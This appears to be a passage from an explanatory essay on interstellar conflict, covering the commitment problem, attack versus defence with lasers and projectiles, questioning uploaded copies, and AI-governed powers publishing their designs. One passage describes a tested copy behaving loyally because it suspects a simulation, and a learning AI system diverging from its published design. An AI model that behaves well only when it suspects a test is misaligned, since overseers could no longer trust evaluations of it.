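Even if the distant power's message is sincere, it cannot guarantee that whoever rules it 1,000 years later will honour that message. Political scientists call this the commitment problem, in which two parties would both gain from an agreement but at least one cannot guarantee that its later self or successor will keep it.

The problem can lead to a war that nobody wants. Suppose Earth and the power each own resources worth 50 units, and a war would destroy a fifth of the total. If Earth struck first, it would have a 60% chance of winning the remaining 80 units, so it could expect 48. Peace is worth 50, so Earth prefers it. But if there is a 10% chance that a changed successor will one day attack and take everything, peace is worth only 45, and striking first looks better. Sincere promises from the present rulers do not help, because Earth's doubts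 are about their successors. The power can make the same calculation about Earth, and knowing that Earth is afraid gives it another reason to strike.

In this example, Earth should strike if the chance of a later attack is above 4%. That threshold depends on how likely a first strike is to succeed. If Earth would win only 30% of the time, it could expect 24 units from a strike, and striking would be justified only if the chance of a later attack were above 52%. Where attacks usually fail, even neighbours who deeply distrust each other can leave each other alone.

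Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) discusses an argument by the philosopher Torres, who applies Hobbes's theory of violence to space. Hobbes thought that people without a government fight over resources, for safety and for reputation until a state strong enough to restrain them all takes charge. Torres argues that nobody could create such a state across interstellar space. Separated colonies would evolve into different species with different emotions, distance would make common institutions impossible, and new weapons would make deterrence unreliable. On Earth, democracies and trading partners seem to fight each other less, but distant colonies might not be democracies or trade with each other. One of them might decide to end all suffering by killing every creature that can suffer.

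John Danaher, the blog's author, argues, contrary to Torres, that isolated colonies would have little to fight about because they share no resources and rarely communicate. He asks why he should care what neighbours 200 light years away are doing. Ćirković, in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, also calls Torres's picture largely flawed.

Danaher's reply deals well with competition for resources but less well with fear. In the example above, Earth attacks because it fears what a successor might do, and isolation makes it harder for Earth to learn that the successor is harmless. Isolation therefore makes peace likely only if it also makes attacks difficult.

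### Whether attackers or defenders have the advantage

In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) imagined a war between two neighbouring galaxies, each controlled by a civilisation with the best technology known physics allows. He concluded that an attacker would have to use far more mass and energy than the defender if both were equally capable and equally paranoid. The podcaster Rob Wiblin explains the argument by comparing three kinds of weapon.

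Lasers give no warning, and a whole galaxy's lasers combined might deliver 10^35 watts to a planet in the next galaxy, enough to blow the Earth apart in a few thousandths of a second. But a beam cannot change course once fired. An attacker 500 light years away sees its target as it was 500 years ago, and the beam takes another 500 years to arrive, so the attacker must predict the target's position over 1,000 years, just as Earth must predict the power's values over 1,000 years. A planet's position is easy to predict, but that of a habitat that moves unpredictably is not, as Finnveden pointed out about threats to colonies.

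A fast projectile can steer towards a moving target but takes longer than light to arrive. If the power fired one at 99% of the speed of light, astronomers on Earth could see the launch about five years before the impact. At 90%, they could see it about 56 years before. The projectile could be deflected instead of destroyed, which would take far less energy than launching it. A laser that gave it a sideways speed of one metre per second two years before impact would make it miss by 63,000 kilometres, about five times the Earth's diameter, unless it could steer back.

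Wiblin considers an invasion fleet the least promising of the three. It has to slow down before it arrives, producing a bright exhaust that everyone can see, and then fight an enemy with all its industry nearby. He suggests defenders spread into billions of habitats on random orbits, build large networks of sensors, and hunt down any self-replicating probes before they multiply.

Earth today meets none of these conditions. Wiblin points out that humanity is still on one planet, whose orbit anyone can predict far into the future. An actor 500 light years away would not need to control a galaxy to threaten Earth. The full output of one star like the Sun, perfectly aimed, would deliver enough energy to blow the planet apart in about a week, and killing everyone on the surface would take much less energy.

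Spreading everything out as a defence uses energy less efficiently than building around stars, so even an advanced civilisation could get more from the same resources if it trusted its neighbours. The argument applies only to attackers who want to gain something. An attacker who valued destruction for its own sake might accept enormous losses. Known physics may also not cover every possible weapon.

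Sandberg and colleagues are less sure who would win. A defender can stockpile far more equipment at home than an attacker can transport. But when a young civilisation appears inside a large power's territory, the power can send forces from every side. Its call for forces reaches settlements on an ever larger sphere, so the forces arriving grow with the square of the time. Earth would be much safer 500 light years outside such a territory than in the middle of it.

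In the discussion on Overcoming Bias, Karnofsky suggested that defence need only be strong enough to keep the peace by making rivals prefer to settle empty space. This could work for as long as empty space remains. A power that had been peaceful while expanding might reconsider when it ran out of unclaimed stars, even if its values had not changed.

### Questioning a copy

People on Earth could question one of the distant power's minds rather than guess what that power wants. If its ruler is an upload and sends a copy of herself with the message, the copy could explain what the message meant and how, on the day she was copied, she would have used a gift. Hanson expects courts to use archived copies in this way, to establish what someone knew and intended at the time.

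A copy can predict the original only if it is told what the original has lived through. The ruler has had 500 years of experience since the message left, and will have 500 more before a gift arrives. People on Earth can't tell the copy about either period, because they don't know what happened in the first and the second hasn't happened yet.

They could invent histories instead. Suppose they ran 1,000 copies at 1,000 times human speed, each through a different imagined millennium. The test would take a year. If none of the copies turned hostile, they could say with 95% confidence that the chance of hostility was below about 0.3%. But this holds only if the invented histories are a fair sample of what could happen to the ruler, and none of them would include a discovery that nobody on Earth had imagined. The test would also have to include the ruler's advisers and rivals, since one of them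 might have replaced her. It would also deceive 1,000 conscious people for 1,000 subjective years each.

The copy might also guess that she was being tested. Hanson thinks uploads would often agree to enter simulations they could not tell from reality, and that anyone in an unusual situation would suspect a simulation and be especially loyal and reliable. A copy who woke among strangers asking about war would have reason to suspect a test. Her good answers would predict the original's conduct only if the original, at home and in power, also suspected a test.

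Few rulers would send a copy anyway. Hanson expects most uploads to fear mind-theft, because a thief could torture or enslave the copy, or learn its secrets. A device he calls a "safe" might solve part of this problem. Two copies, one from each side, talk freely inside a sealed computer, which then releases a single bit, such as yes or no. The ruler's copy could reveal secret evidence of her good intentions to a copy of a negotiator from Earth, and outsiders would learn only the verdict. But the safe would run on Earth's hardware, so the ruler would have to trust its owners not to open it. The verdict would also be about her intentions 500 years ago.

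### Open designs, safe deals and strong defences

If AI systems govern the distant power, it could publish their design. Researchers on Earth could run the same system, predict what it would do and compare the predictions with what their telescopes later showed. A clear mismatch would show that the design was false or out of date. Centuries of agreement would be good evidence, but only about the kinds of situation that had come up. A system that learned would gradually diverge from the published version, as the ruler does from her copy. The power could also keep a second, secret system in charge of its weapons. Even an honest power would take a risk by publishing, because enemies could search the design for flaws.

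Some deals need little goodwill later on. For example, Earth and the power could exchange scientific knowledge by both transmitting continuously, with each side stopping if the other does. This would avoid the 1,000-year rounds needed if each sent one discovery and waited for the next. If the power stopped, Earth would find out 500 years later and would have sent 500 years of discoveries for nothing. That loss is bearable if each year's discoveries are worth little on their own and none of them is dangerous.

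Sandberg and colleagues suggest that agreements made before colonists leave could hold even after the colonies lose contact, especially if the agreements partly enforce themselves. Two rivals could also discourage invasion with a scorched-earth policy, in which each would destroy its own resources rather than let an invader take them. This deters only invaders who want the resources, and the defenders must be willing to carry it out or let a machine decide. If the machine had a 0.01% chance each year of acting by mistake, there would be about a 10% chance that it destroyed its owners' home within 1,000 years. Over a much longer time, the expansion of the universe will separate clusters of galaxies so completely that civilisations in different clusters won't need to guard against each other. This won't help two neighbours 500 light years apart in the same galaxy, because gravity holds the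 galaxy together.

Strong defences require the least trust of all, once a civilisation can build them, but some could frighten a neighbour. Wiblin recommends keeping hidden weapons for a counter-attack, but these could also be used for a first strike. If the distant power detected them, it would see them as they were 500 years earlier, and if it asked what they were for, it would wait 1,000 years for the reply. Given the commitment problem, that could be enough to provoke the attack the weapons were meant to prevent. Scattered habitats, sensors and short-range lasers would protect Earth without threatening anyone so far away. With these defences, people on Earth could live fairly safely beside a power they did not trust, but it would still be unsafe to send that power a dangerous design.
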